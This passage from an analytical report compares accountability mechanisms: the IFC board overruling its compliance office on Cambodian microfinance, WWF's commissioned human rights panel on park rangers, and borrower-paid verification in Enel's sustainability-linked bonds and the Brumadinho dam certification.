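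CAO's head serves for five years, renewable once, and can never work for the World Bank Group afterwards, which removes one reason for going easy on IFC. CAO's senior staff cannot join IFC or MIGA for two years after leaving, but CAO and the institution's human resources managers can agree exceptions. The head receives no performance rating or performance-related pay. Only the boards can remove the head, and only for cause. The head can challenge a removal before the World Bank Group's administrative tribunal.

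The board also has a limited power over investigations. If CAO decides to investigate, management has ten business days to ask the board for a review, and the board has another ten to decide, which it can extend. The review is supposed to be technical, so the board checks, for example, that CAO's appraisal considered whether there were signs of harm, but may not decide whether CAO weighed those signs correctly. If the board doesn't act in time, the investigation goes ahead. Complainants have no equivalent right to challenge a decision not to investigate.

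The policy bars the board from editing an investigation report. It is less clear about what happens when the board simply disagrees with one.

### The board's decision on Cambodia

In 2022, CAO received a complaint about microfinance loans to poor households in Cambodia, filed on behalf of 18 borrowers. IFC's *Management Report* (2026) says that the complaint involved 13 direct and indirect IFC investments in six Cambodian institutions, and that IFC's financing in the country had supported credit for about 400,000 small businesses a year.

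CAO decided in June 2023 that an investigation was justified. IFC's board then gave itself until 28 July to uphold or overturn the decision, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Cambodia International Finance Corporation needs extra time to review and decide* (2023). The investigation went ahead, and under the policy's timetable a draft was due by about the summer of 2024. The final report is dated October 2025, and IFC's response is dated February 2026, well over 50 business days later.

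CAO concluded that IFC had breached its sustainability policy in its checks and supervision, and that this had harmed borrowers. The harms included loss of land, hunger and an increased risk of suicide, according to the Bank Information Center's *BIC's Statement on the World Bank Group Board's Interference with Independent Accountability* (2026). ICIJ (2026), a network of investigative journalists, reported that an earlier draft had described the lenders' problems in far more detail than the version that went to the board. The difference alone does not show improper pressure, since drafts can change for legitimate reasons after IFC and the complainants comment on them.

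IFC's management replied that it had taken significant action on aggressive lending and debt collection. It also argued that the policies CAO cited did not apply to microfinance, so the investigation fell outside CAO's remit. On 23 June 2026, the board approved what it called a special management action plan for the 18 complainants and recognised that "there has been no policy noncompliance" (IFC, 2026). Human Rights Watch's *Cambodia World Bank's IFC Rejects Microfinance Harm Findings* (2026) describes a plan to help the complainants use existing complaint procedures in Cambodia. On 24 June, CAO published its 142-page report, which found policy noncompliance.

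The Bank Information Center, which campaigns on development finance, called the board's action unprecedented. It also said the action freed management from any duty to plan remedies, which is too strong, because the board approved a plan and asked CAO to monitor it. But the plan only addresses harm to 18 people and contains no admission that IFC broke a rule. If CAO follows the usual procedure, it will check whether those people received the promised support, but it will have no mandate to check how IFC supervises its other microfinance investments.

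A reasonable argument for the board's position is that the board approves IFC's policies, and a complaints office that stretched them to cover new subjects would be making rules instead of checking compliance. The 2023 review had not settled the point because it was limited to technical matters. But an auditor needs a criterion that both sides know in advance, and the board settled this one after seeing the result. Both ENDS's *Statement on CAO Cambodia Microfinance* (2026) argues that CAO cannot be predictable if the board can reject its findings case by case.

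CAO's head resigned two days after the vote. In *Announcement of Resignation of CAO Director General, Janine Ferretti*, Ferretti (2026) wrote that she had decided to step down "in the wake of the Board's decision", effective 1 August. In July, the board told CAO to suspend its open cases about consumer protection in microfinance and to take no new ones while the board discussed the policy (CAO, 2026).

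None of this required the board to remove Ferretti or rewrite her report, the two acts the policy guards against most carefully. The policy does not explicitly allow suspending a whole class of cases, but it gives the boards the final say on what it means. CAO is therefore well protected from IFC's management but much less so from the board.

### The merger

On 8 June 2026, two weeks before the Cambodia vote, the boards approved a single Independent Accountability Mechanism to replace CAO. It will combine CAO with the Inspection Panel and the World Bank's Dispute Resolution Service.

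Two offices handle complaints about projects of the World Bank itself, which lends mainly to governments. The Inspection Panel investigates compliance, and the Dispute Resolution Service arranges mediation. CAO does both, and its head decides whether to investigate, subject to the technical review, whereas the Panel has traditionally made a recommendation to the board. The Panel also appears to monitor less routinely than CAO. Management was carrying out a plan in both Panel cases in the task force's sample, but the list mentions verification by the Panel only for a coastal project in Togo and not for a road in Bolivia.

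According to the World Bank Group's *Move Creates One Integrated WBG Independent Accountability Mechanism* (2026), the boards chose the merger because one body should be simpler for complainants to navigate, and as part of a wider effort to reduce fragmentation across the group. The boards promised that the new body would report directly to them and that its policy would not weaken existing protections. They also said that the merger would not affect active or pending cases.

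A single point of entry for complaints could help villagers, who may well not know which part of the World Bank Group has financed a dam. However, few cases seem to need both sides of the group to work together. The task force found only one joint dispute resolution case since 2021, concerning hydropower in Cameroon. In Accountability Counsel's *World Bank weighs consolidating its three accountability mechanisms*, the organization's Stephanie Amoako said that the task force's own draft showed the existing bodies to be "generally working well", and asked whether integration would improve outcomes.

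CAO had given its own view in April. In CAO's *Statement on the Draft Report on Integration* (2026), it said that the three bodies should ideally agree on a common policy before anyone changed their structure. It also doubted that this was a good time to attempt one, because people disagreed about which protections to strengthen and the work would take staff away from cases. The task force had offered three structures:

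- The first would share functions such as the intake of complaints and otherwise keep the existing bodies largely as they were. CAO considered this practical and the least disruptive.
- The second would have separate heads for compliance and dispute resolution, with shared support staff. CAO warned of conflicts over money and priorities, and noted that the Inter-American Development Bank had abandoned a similar arrangement.
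- The third would integrate the bodies more fully. CAO thought that this could achieve more but would carry a greater risk of disrupting cases.

The boards chose one body with one head. This avoids the divided leadership that CAO feared, but it settles the structure before the policy. CAO also thought a merged body might help complainants when a private company refuses to act, because it could draw on the World Bank's relations with governments to find another remedy. The people living near the Philippine coal plants had asked for something similar.

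Critics objected to the process as well as the plan. The Centre for Financial Accountability's *Recommendations on the draft report on the potential integration* (2026) criticised the task force for concentrating on administrative reorganisation and neglecting structural gaps. Dustin Schäfer of the environmental group Urgewald, writing in the Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026), pointed out that the public saw the task force's final report only after the boards had voted. Outside groups therefore could not check what had changed since the draft. He also thought that staff of the existing bodies had too small a part in designing their replacement. A guest opinion in Devex, *The World Bank Group has a rare chance to fix its accountability*, was more hopeful. It argued that integration could make the system more accessible and effective if the boards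 preserved communities' access and strengthened the existing protections. Amoako said the Cambodia decision had heightened fears of weaker oversight of IFC, according to ICIJ's *International Finance Corporation watchdog in turmoil following scathing report on microfinance* (2026).

The choice of a leader was an early test of the promise not to regress. CAO's policy guarantees civil society two of the six seats on the selection committee. A coalition of civil society groups said in an open letter (Eurodad, *CSOs call on the World Bank Group*) that it would treat any lower standard as a breach of the promise. In the meantime, the boards filled the vacancies with people who already had other jobs. The head of the World Bank Group's evaluation office took over the Dispute Resolution Service in July, according to the World Bank (2026). Ibrahim Pam, who chairs the Inspection Panel, became acting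 head of CAO on 2 August, as CAO (2026) had announced.

On 4 November 2026, the boards named Um Woo-chong as the first head of the merged body, to start on 18 January 2027. He spent three decades at the Asian Development Bank, including as managing director general from 2021 to 2024, and then led a non-profit energy alliance, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-ADB official Um Woo-chong named World Bank Group vice president* (2026). He therefore comes from outside the World Bank Group, as CAO's policy would have required, but he spent most of his career in the management of a similar lender. It is unclear whether civil society groups had seats on the committee that selected him.

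The boards said in June that they would develop the new body's policy in consultation with interested groups. In July, Schäfer reported that nobody had yet written it, and no draft appears to have been published by the time of Um's appointment. The policy will have to specify whether the new head can open an investigation without the board's permission, and whether the board can overrule the findings. In the meantime, the three existing bodies work under their own policies, so CAO's 2021 rules still apply to the RCBC case.

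## Review panels appointed by the organisation under review

An organisation that appoints a review panel writes the panel's rules, usually after learning what it is accused of, whereas CAO works under rules that existed before any particular complaint. WWF announced such a review on 4 March 2019, the day BuzzFeed News published its first article on abuses by park rangers. WWF's international board set up a subcommittee to appoint the panel, according to WWF-Singapore's *An update to our supporters* (2019). Navi Pillay, a former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, chaired the panel. The other members were John Knox, the former UN special rapporteur, and Kathy MacKinnon, who chaired the World Commission on Protected Areas at the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN).

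### The panel's task and evidence

The terms of reference required the panel to assess WWF's role in connection with the allegations, propose ways of preventing similar cases, and advise on future approaches to conservation. The terms covered allegations that BuzzFeed News and the *Kathmandu Post* had published in March and April 2019 about protected areas in Cameroon, the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the Republic of the Congo, Nepal and India.

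In *Embedding Human Rights in Nature Conservation*, Pillay, Knox and MacKinnon (2020) examined what WWF had known about murders, rapes and beatings allegedly committed by rangers, whether it had gone on supporting the rangers, and whether it had done enough to prevent abuse and help victims. They did not try to determine whether the rangers had committed the alleged abuses, so their findings are about WWF, much as CAO's findings are about IFC.

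The law firm Kingsley Napley supplied a fact-finding team that answered only to the panel. The team and the panel read a large volume of documents and interviewed current and former staff. WWF gave them every document they requested. The panel also invited submissions from the public. The pandemic prevented its planned visits to the places concerned, so its members spoke to people by telephone and video instead.

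The panel therefore had much stronger evidence about WWF's offices than about the villages. It criticised a WWF complaints hotline because most Indigenous people could not reach it by telephone or email, but many of them would have found the panel equally hard to reach.

### WWF's own promises as criteria

WWF had made many commitments on human rights. It adopted principles on Indigenous Peoples in 1996. In 2009 it joined other conservation organisations in a framework that committed them to respect human rights and avoid contributing to violations. In a 2010 document, it promised audits, complaint procedures and checks on partners. The panel assessed WWF against these commitments, international human rights law and the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which are not legally binding.

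Under the Guiding Principles, what an organisation must do depends on its connection to the harm:

- If it causes the harm, it should stop.
- If it contributes to harm by others, it should end its contribution and use its influence over them to reduce what remains.
- If it has not contributed but a partner's harm is directly linked to its work, the right response depends on several factors, including how severe the harm is.

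In the panel's view, WWF breached its responsibility if it did too little about allegations it knew of, but not simply by continuing to fund rangers after learning of them. The panel therefore had to judge how much action was enough.

### What the panel found

| Country | WWF's connection with the rangers | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Cameroon | Equipment, bonuses and approval of funding for patrols | Staff heard of beatings as early as 2008, but WWF had no adequate response until it began to improve in 2016 |
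| Democratic Republic of the Congo | Co-management of Salonga National Park, with money and technical support | WWF did not fulfil its human rights commitments |
| Central African Republic | Co-management, with logistics, money and training | No evidence that WWF had obtained weapons for rangers, and praise for a local human rights centre |
| Republic of the Congo | Salaries, bonuses and equipment | WWF should have dealt with human rights before signing a new agreement with the government in 2016 |
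| Nepal | Training, food and vehicles, through the government | WWF's office treated allegations against officials as the government's business |
| India | Boots, jackets and vehicles, with no role in managing the park | WWF's support was "measured and appropriate" |

The most serious findings concerned Salonga. WWF agreed in August 2015 to manage the park jointly with the state parks agency, without carefully assessing the risk of abuse. In December 2016 its field staff reported allegations to senior managers in the country. The managers decided the following March to investigate but never did, apparently because they expected the parks agency to resist. WWF International, the network's Swiss headquarters, took charge only after outside groups raised detailed allegations in 2018. It commissioned two investigations and adopted an action plan in April 2019. By July 2020, some rangers had received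 training and some cases had gone to the military authorities, but there had been no prosecutions. The parks agency had not approved the code of conduct, and most of the plan had not been carried out.

An outsider would have struggled to discover the March 2017 decision, which was later abandoned. The decision is also strong evidence against WWF, because it shows that managers recognised the need for an investigation two years before the press reports.

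In the Republic of the Congo, the panel examined consent for a proposed protected area at Messok Dja. The government had identified the site in 2011, but WWF did not start engaging with the affected communities until 2017. Its local staff then misunderstood basic parts of the consent process. The panel held WWF International responsible because it had given the staff too little guidance.

Responsibility within the network was hard to locate. WWF International ran the offices in the Congo Basin, WWF-US ran the one in Nepal, and 36 legally independent national organisations raised much of the money. The international board could not give these organisations orders. Its only legal sanction was to withdraw the panda logo, which it had never done. Before 2019, none of the funding agreements the panel reviewed between national organisations and country offices required human rights checks.

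The panel also found that staff were reluctant to pass on what they knew about allegations because they feared scaring off donors or offending governments. This is a problem for any funder that relies on a recipient's own reports, since the recipient may see bad news as a threat to the next grant.

### The Interior Department's memo

In September 2020, two months before the panel reported, Kate MacGregor, deputy secretary of the US Department of the Interior, set out the department's own conclusions in a memo. The same memo led to the changes in how FWS and USAID shared responsibility for ranger funding. Lang (2020) quotes it at length in *US government stops funding to WWF, WCS and other conservation organisations*.

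FWS had asked recipients for information in November 2019, and MacGregor described their replies as "not uniformly thorough or responsible". The Wildlife Conservation Society called the request too burdensome and offered limited material. African Parks disclosed that in 2019 it had run and closed three investigations into alleged human rights violations, without any documented notice to FWS. More broadly, MacGregor complained that recipients investigated allegations against themselves and received the results in confidential reports, which the government saw late or not at all. She also criticised the State Department for relying on partners, including WWF, to find out whether organisations with US funding were involved in abuses.

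The department withheld $12.3 million. MacGregor proposed that FWS stop funding rangers and other law enforcement, require the consent of Indigenous Peoples before a programme began, and make recipients report internal investigations immediately. The reporting proposal had little visible effect on the awards GAO later audited, where FWS's terms still referred only to "significant developments".

WWF told the department that other federal officials had instructed it not to hand over internal reports. MacGregor recorded this explanation in a footnote and added that the department eventually received the documents. If WWF was right, the government shares the blame for the delay, but the footnote identifies the officials only as "other federal parties".

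WWF also wrote to the leaders of the House Natural Resources Committee in October 2020. A year later, the committee's Republican staff cited the letter in a briefing for a hearing. Weaver and Yi (2021), in *Remote Oversight Hearing on "Promoting Human Rights in International Conservation"*, expected WWF to dispute the memo, point to its new safeguards and argue that little of its funding went to armed law enforcement. The last argument depends on which grants are counted. WWF-US received about $333 million in federal grants between 2004 and July 2019. Of this, $9.9 million, or 3 per cent, was specifically for armed rangers or law enforcement officers, but nearly half came through grants that at least partly supported anti-poaching or park management work involving them.

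### What a funder and a panel can each obtain

A funder can question several recipients at once, search the government's own files and stop paying. The Interior Department did all three, while WWF's panel could do none. However, a funder's contract may not cover the organisation that holds the evidence. WWF-US almost always passed its federal grants on, mainly to WWF International. Under one budget, FWS money went through WWF-US and then African Parks to cover 32 per cent of the $321.75 monthly cost of each of 110 rangers at Odzala-Kokoua National Park.

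The panel could follow a decision from a field office to Switzerland regardless of which office had signed the grant. It also appears to have had better access than Congress did. Weaver and Yi report that WWF gave the congressional committee four internal reports but let its staff read, not keep, a fifth about Salonga. But the panel's access depended on WWF's cooperation and did not extend to organisations such as African Parks or to the governments that employed the rangers.

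Neither inquiry set out to hear victims and decide what had happened to them, but an investigation by the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) came closer. It followed a formal complaint in 2018 about rangers in the Republic of the Congo from Survival International, which campaigns for Indigenous Peoples. The draft report, which MacGregor quoted, included evidence from a Baka man's widow, who said her husband was treated so badly in prison that he died soon after his release. The draft also recorded that WWF and, initially, UNDP staff had ignored reports of abuse for several years.

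### Can a commissioned panel be independent?

Campaigners doubted the WWF review from the start. Rainforest Foundation UK's *WWF's 'review' of alleged murders, rape, torture and expulsion* (2019) described Kingsley Napley as a specialist in "reputation protection". It objected that the review had no timetable and covered only cases reported in the press, and that WWF had not committed to respecting its findings. Stephen Corry, then head of Survival International, said WWF had commissioned reports before, ignored those that confirmed abuses and required their authors to keep them confidential.

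In September 2019, the two groups wrote to Pillay and asked whether witnesses could give evidence in confidence and whether the panel would do any fieldwork. They had learned of the panel's call for evidence from a tweet by Knox (Survival International, 2019). The panel had allowed only six weeks for submissions, in which a remote community would have needed to hear of the call, read it in a language it understood and find a way to reply.

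Their concerns about scope and access proved well founded, but the panel was not lenient with WWF. Rainforest Foundation UK's *WWF's lack of contrition as Independent Review finds systemic failings* (2020) relied heavily on the panel's findings to call for compensation and disciplinary action. The foundation still considered the published cases "the tip of the iceberg" and wanted new investigations into the rest. The panel seems to have had real freedom to reach its own conclusions but much less say over which questions it examined.

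Organisations can defend commissioned reviews by citing speed, access and expertise. Speed is the weakest argument here. WWF announced its review immediately, but the panel sat for 19 months, while GAO took about 13 months to produce its first report on the same subject. Access is the strongest argument, as the Salonga chronology shows. WWF also found panellists who knew both human rights and conservation, a rare combination, but experts in a small field tend to have connections within it. For example, WWF and the IUCN commission that MacKinnon chaired were both founding members of an alliance to support rangers. Nothing suggests that this affected her judgement, but a permanent complaints office would normally have a rule for deciding whether such a link mattered.

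Day (2020) concluded in *Independent Panel Reports On WWF And Makes Case For Accountability* that conservation organisations need effective accountability mechanisms. The terms of reference did not allow WWF's panel to take up a case that no journalist had reported, but a permanent office could do so.

### Who controls the report and what follows

How far readers can rely on a commissioned report depends on who sets its scope, controls the text, may publish it and checks what happens afterwards. WWF set the scope, and the panel members put their names to the text. WWF published the full report on 24 November 2020, a week after the date on its cover, together with a 64-page response.

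Publication matters because it lets readers check how others use the findings. WWF's *Embedding Human Rights in Conservation* stresses that the panel found no evidence of staff having "directed, participated in, or encouraged any abuses". The panel's summary makes no such statement about encouragement, and notes that nobody had accused staff of directing or taking part in the abuses. WWF's critics were also selective. Rainforest Foundation UK and Greenpeace both quoted the panel as finding that WWF had not fulfilled its human rights commitments, but left out the end of the sentence, which limits the finding to activities at Salonga. In their *Statement of the Independent Panel of Experts*, Pillay and colleagues declined to summarise the report further or answer media requests, so any further summaries came from other people.

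Nobody outside African Parks could make the same check on its three investigations when they closed, because even FWS did not know about them. African Parks had set the investigators' task, received the results and decided that its funder did not need to take further action. Such an inquiry may be thorough and honest, but a funder that learns only its conclusion must rely almost entirely on the organisation's word.

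For WWF, the panel made 50 general recommendations and 29 for particular countries. The table compares some of them with WWF's later accounts.

| What the panel recommended | What WWF later reported |
|---|---|
| A new agreement for Salonga with conditions for supporting rangers | It finalised an agreement in 2021 that put human rights "at the centre" |
| A revised agreement with the Republic of the Congo as a condition of continuing the partnership | It was still working on the revision in early 2024 |
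| Complaint mechanisms in each country | The share of offices with a published complaints channel rose from 63 per cent in November 2021 to 100 per cent in December 2023 |
| A representative of Indigenous Peoples on the international board | The board approved the appointment of Ramy Bulan, a land rights lawyer, in 2023 |
| An outside review of progress, published by the end of 2022 | It published an external evaluation covering the period to March 2024 |

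WWF also screened for environmental and social risks in the areas where it works. In December 2022, it reported that it had screened or was screening 289 of 374 areas, or 77 per cent. It put the figure at 280 of 291, or 96 per cent, by January 2024. The percentage rose because the total number of areas fell, even though the number screened or in screening also fell by nine. WWF may have had good reasons to merge or drop areas, but the percentages alone suggest far more new screening than the counts do.

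The follow-up also used a different criterion from the one promised. In 2021, WWF promised an independent assessment of progress against the panel's recommendations. The evaluation it eventually published instead measured progress against the commitments WWF had made at the start of its three-year programme, and estimated that WWF had implemented 93 per cent of them. The commitments overlap with the recommendations, but WWF wrote them itself, just as IFC's management writes the plan that CAO monitors. WWF adds that communities were "seeing and feeling the improvements", but the 93 per cent figure cannot support that claim by itself. WWF had already carried out one commitment with little apparent effect. The complaints process it launched in January 2016 had received no complaints by the end of 2017.

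The panel also wanted a permanent check, and it supported WWF's plan for an ombudsperson provided the office could investigate complaints, monitor the local complaint mechanisms and recommend remedies. In its response, WWF (2020) said the office would resolve disputes, assess compliance and give advice. WWF appointed Gina Barbieri in 2021 and adopted the office's operating rules in March 2023. By early 2024 it was recruiting her successor, who would focus on problem-solving and mediation. WWF's *Independent Review*, a later page from WWF-US, describes an office that provides "conflict resolution services" when required and does not mention compliance. As at CAO, mediation does not produce a finding on whether the organisation kept its promises.

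## Verification reports paid for by borrowers and issuers

WWF set the scope of its panel's review after the allegations had appeared. A private lender or bond buyer can agree on the scope with the borrower before lending, in a contract that specifies what the borrower promises, who will check it and what a failure will cost.

### Covenants and the Equator Principles

A covenant is a promise in a loan agreement. If a mining company covenants to follow an environmental plan and then ignores the plan, it has broken its contract with the bank. The bank can demand a remedy, withhold money it has not yet paid out or, in a serious case, declare a default and call in the loan. Banks rarely want to go that far, because a default can cost them money too.

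Many banks that finance dams, mines and pipelines have signed the Equator Principles, a voluntary standard that relies heavily on IFC's Performance Standards. The current text, Equator Principles (2019), took effect for all signatories in October 2020. For Category A projects, which have the most serious potential effects, an independent consultant reviews the borrower's environmental and social assessment before the bank lends. The loan documents must then include covenants on compliance, as the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright explains in *Revised Equator Principles may make projects more costly to finance*.

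Monitoring continues for the life of the loan. According to Open Risk Manual's *Equator Principle 9*, the bank must require independent monitoring of every Category A project, and of less risky Category B projects where appropriate. An independent environmental and social consultant should do this, or the borrower can hire outside experts to verify its own monitoring information, which it then shares with the bank. The borrower usually pays either way, but a consultant who reports to the bank has more freedom to look beyond the borrower's data. Signatories to the Equator Principles issued guidance in 2022 on selecting these consultants and defining their tasks.

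A consultant who visits a dam site can count the rebuilt houses, read the complaints log and talk to the families who moved. Such a visit is closer to GAO's fieldwork than to a check of figures, and it may well uncover harm. But the report goes to the lenders, and residents seldom see it. The Principles require a grievance mechanism for the project but do not provide an office like CAO to investigate the banks. Instead, each bank carries out an independent review of whether its procedures and staff responsibilities meet the Principles, using a sample of its business.

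### Limited and reasonable assurance

A bond may have thousands of holders, who cannot each send a consultant, so they rely on the issuer's published figures and on a verifier the issuer pays, often an accounting firm. This arrangement is central to sustainability-linked bonds, which let a company spend the money on anything but tie the interest rate to a sustainability target. The market's voluntary guidelines call for verification at least once a year until the last test date has passed.

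Accountants offer two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the verifier gathers enough evidence that it is unlikely to miss a significant error, and then gives a positive opinion, for instance that the company has stated its emissions fairly in all material respects. For limited assurance, the verifier does less work and accepts a higher risk of missing an error. It then gives a weaker, negatively worded conclusion that nothing has come to its attention to suggest that the figure is materially wrong.

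Suppose a power company reports how much carbon dioxide it emits per unit of electricity. To give limited assurance, a verifier might check with staff how they calculated the figure, redo the arithmetic and ask about any unusual change from the previous year. To give reasonable assurance, the verifier would also test the company's internal controls and trace readings from a sample of power stations back to meters and fuel records.

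Both levels allow small errors. If a verifier treats anything below 5 per cent as immaterial, a company that emits 150 grams per unit could report 145 and still receive a clean report. This would hardly matter in a general sustainability report, but if a bond set the limit at 148 grams, the error would let the company avoid a penalty.

### Enel's target of 148 grams

Enel, an Italian energy company, is the largest issuer of sustainability-linked bonds. It sold ten bonds between July 2021 and June 2022 that committed it to reduce its direct emissions from power generation to 148 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour in 2023. Enel's *Sustainability-Linked Financing Report* puts the 2022 figure at 229 grams, so the company had to cut its emissions intensity by more than a third in a year.

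It reached 160 grams, according to TwentyFour Asset Management's *Small miss for Enel, big step for the sector*. This was 30 per cent lower than in 2022 and 56 per cent lower than in 2017, but 12 grams above the target. The interest rate on all ten bonds therefore rose by 25 basis points (0.25 percentage points). The table shows the cost, based on the amounts in Energy Connects' *Enel Forced to Raise Coupons on $11 Billion of ESG Bonds*.

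| Bonds | Amount outstanding | Extra interest per year at 0.25% |
|---|---|---|
| Five in euros | €5.75 billion | €14.4 million |
| Five in US dollars | $4.75 billion | $11.9 million |

An investor with €100,000 in a bond that had paid 0.5 per cent would now receive €750 a year instead of €500. TwentyFour estimated Enel's total extra cost at about €83 million over the remaining life of the bonds. Before the miss, IEEFA, an energy finance research group, had estimated that a miss would cost Enel roughly €25 million a year, or about 1 per cent of its interest bill.

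Enel said that it had burned more coal than expected because Russia's invasion of Ukraine disrupted gas supplies, and that its emissions were still in line with its long-term climate commitment. Both points may be fair, but neither affected the interest rate. Enel's contract contained a number, a date and a price, so nobody had to establish who was at fault. If Enel had only promised to reduce its impact on the climate, investors would have had to argue about whether the war excused the coal. GAO faced that kind of problem in Tanzania, where USAID and its partner disagreed about what the partner had understood.

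A company can also make progress on a precise target without reducing total emissions. Enel sold its Russian power plants in 2022, which lowered its average emissions because most of their capacity was conventional. If the new owner runs the plants as before, their emissions continue, but a verifier could still correctly confirm Enel's lower figure. The Anthropocene Fixed Income Institute, a think tank, warned in Energy Connects' *Top Issuer in $250 Billion ESG Bond Market Risks Trigger Event* that Enel could not repeat that reduction. IEEFA still considered the 2023 target robust after Enel had restated its 2017 baseline to exclude the sale.

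Verifying this figure also cannot show whether ash or dirty water from a plant has harmed people living nearby. Few issuers ask verifiers to look at such harm. Berrada, Engelhardt and colleagues (2022) examined 336 bonds in *The Economics of Sustainability-Linked Bonds* and found that about 85 per cent had purely environmental targets, while fewer than 2 per cent addressed social or governance matters.

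The penalty goes to the bondholders, who may profit from the failure, rather than to those neighbours. MNI's *Enel (Baa1/BBB): SLB Step Event* (2024), a market note, reported that the affected bonds outperformed by 10 to 20 basis points around the announcement. A few issuers instead promise to buy carbon offsets or give money to charity if they miss a target, but almost 95 per cent of the bonds in the study by Berrada and colleagues paid investors more interest.

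### Easy targets and small penalties

Berrada and colleagues set out when a penalty should change a company's behaviour. Let G be the penalty and f the cost of making an effort to meet the target. The chance of success is p₁ with the effort and p₀ without it, and R is the interest rate over the period. The effort pays for itself if:

G × (p₁ − p₀) / (1 + R) > f

Enel's penalty of €83 million can serve as G. If extra work would have raised Enel's chance of success from 40 to 80 per cent (both figures are invented), the expected saving would have been about €33 million before discounting. The bonds would have given Enel a reason to spend up to that amount on reducing emissions, but no more. That would cover little of the cost of replacing power stations, although a company may also have other reasons to cut emissions, such as its reputation or rising carbon prices.

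The same researchers then compared companies that issued the bonds with companies that did not, before and after the issue. They found that issuers reduced their emissions intensity about 7 percentage points a year faster, against an average annual reduction of about 6 per cent. This is the strongest evidence that the bonds affect conduct, but a company that already plans to close its coal plants has good reason to issue such a bond, and the comparison may not remove that effect entirely. Intensity can also fall because a company sells plants. The researchers measured the effect of the whole package, including the target, the penalty and the publicity, so they cannot tell how much the verifier contributed.

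In *Pricing of Sustainability-Linked Bonds*, Feldhütter and colleagues (2024) estimated that the average probability of a company missing its target was between 14 and 39 per cent, and concluded that companies choose targets they can easily reach. "Easily" seems too strong if the probability is near 39 per cent. GlobalCapital's *SLBs are missing targets. Good* defends the issuers by pointing to the first large round of tests, in which some companies failed. But those failures do not refute the estimate, which implies that a fair number of companies would miss their targets.

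A target can be hard for a company to meet and still do too little for the climate. The Climate Bonds Initiative, a non-profit, judged more than 80 per cent of 768 bonds issued from 2018 to November 2023 to be out of line with global climate goals, according to InvestmentNews' *Sustainability-linked bond market worth $280B isn't working* (2024). A verifier normally takes the target as given, so it would have no reason to mention such a shortfall in a yearly report.

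Some issuers can also avoid the penalty. Maia Godemer of the research firm BloombergNEF studied 111 bonds and found that issuers could redeem a quarter of them before any penalty applied, according to InvestmentNews' *ESG-linked bonds add clauses that let them escape financial penalties*. An issuer that expects to miss its target could repay such a bond early and owe no penalty, even if the failure is accurately reported. Other contracts let the company adjust its target.

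Where a penalty does apply, it is usually small. ABN AMRO's *Sustainability-linked bond market at a crossroads* gives a typical increase of 0.25 percentage points and a range of 0.20 to 0.50. Investment Magazine's *SLBs and the often tenuous link to sustainability* (2025) points out that this may not be onerous for a large company, especially one that has already budgeted for it. In January 2024, Enel sold a €750 million bond with a target of 125 grams for 2026 and a second target for the share of its investment that meets EU green criteria. If Enel misses either target, the rate will rise by 0.25 percentage points, according to a company announcement carried by FinancialReports. That would cost about €1.9 million a year.

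Investors appear to have lost some enthusiasm. IEEFA's *Sustainability-Linked Bonds* (2025) describes a continued market slowdown in the first half of 2025 and growing scrutiny of the market's credibility, although its analysts think more varied structures could revive it. Supporters see Enel's missed target as good news. Josephine Richardson of the Anthropocene Fixed Income Institute told Bloomberg that it showed "targets can be ambitious" and that the higher interest could protect investors (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). She has a point, since Enel published a result that cost it money and the contract worked as intended.

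Raising the penalties would give companies a stronger reason to meet their targets, but also to pressure the verifier, which depends on them for its fees.

### The dam at Brumadinho

Vale, one of the world's largest iron ore producers, owned a dam that held back mining waste above Brumadinho in south-eastern Brazil. Brazilian rules require a specialist auditor to declare each such dam stable and the owner to submit the declaration to the national mining agency twice a year. Without this declaration, operations at the dam must stop, according to iG's *Justiça alemã decide se TÜV Süd responderá por tragédia em Brumadinho* (2026). An auditor's refusal to declare the dam stable could therefore cost Vale far more than Enel paid for missing its target.

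The Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German certification company, declared the dam stable in 2018. The dam collapsed four months later, on 25 January 2019. The mud crushed a Vale dining hall, destroyed parts of the nearby countryside, and killed 270 people, or 272 counting two unborn children.

The declaration relied on a safety factor of 1.09, according to Folhapress's *Ação civil na Alemanha contra empresa ligada a Brumadinho tem novas audiências* (2026). A safety factor is the ratio of a slope's strength to the forces that could make it slide, so 1.09 means that the engineers calculated a margin of 9 per cent. Someone who knew only that the dam had a certificate could not tell how large the margin was. A technical expert appointed by a court in Munich, where relatives and survivors are suing TÜV SÜD, is to assess whether 9 per cent was enough.

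The claimants in the lawsuit also cite internal messages from May 2018 in which TÜV SÜD employees reportedly worried about losing contracts with Vale if they refused to declare certain structures stable (Estado de Minas' *Caso Brumadinho*, 2026). In a separate US case, the authorities alleged that Vale had removed auditors and firms that threatened its ability to obtain stability declarations, according to a case record at NYU Law. If both accounts are accurate, the engineers had reason to believe that refusing would lose them the client and that Vale would then look for someone more willing, and a reader of the certificate would have seen no sign of this pressure.

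TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility. In Estado de Minas' *Brumadinho* (2026), it maintains that the declarations were lawful and met technical standards, that the dam was stable when its subsidiary issued them, and that an official inspection in November 2018 found no safety problems. The German parent company also argues that qualified engineers in Brazil prepared the declarations without its involvement, and that nobody has conclusively shown that the certification caused the collapse. The inspection supports TÜV SÜD's case much less if the officials relied on its certificate instead of testing the dam themselves.

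State prosecutors in Brazil allege that TÜV SÜD's Brazilian office knew of the risks and issued a false report. The Munich court began questioning the company's engineers on 2 December 2026. It wants to know what risks they identified in 2018, what analysis supported the declaration and what the company knew at the time. Like CAO's rules, this approach avoids judging the work in hindsight.

### What Vale told its investors

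Vale also used the certificates to reassure investors, stating in its sustainability reports that all of its dams were certified as stable. In April 2022, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what listed companies tell investors, charged Vale with making false and misleading claims. SEC (2022) alleged that Vale had manipulated safety audits and obtained fraudulent stability certificates since 2016, and that the collapse had reduced its market value by more than $4 billion. Vale denied the allegations and said it would defend itself vigorously.

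Eleven months later, Vale agreed to settle for $55.9 million, subject to court approval. The SEC's *Brazilian Mining Company to Pay $55.9 Million to Settle Charges* (2023) lists a $25 million civil penalty and $30.9 million in repaid gains and interest. The settlement equalled about a third of 1 per cent of Vale's net profit the year before, which was $16.7 billion. Natalie Unterstell, who heads a Brazilian policy institute, told The Brazilian Report that the amount was disproportionately low and would discourage companies from being transparent.

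Enel's penalty was also small, but its investors knew the amount in advance and learned within four months of the end of 2023 that they would receive it. Vale had set no penalty in advance for being wrong about its dams, and one was determined only after a disaster, a federal lawsuit and more than four years.

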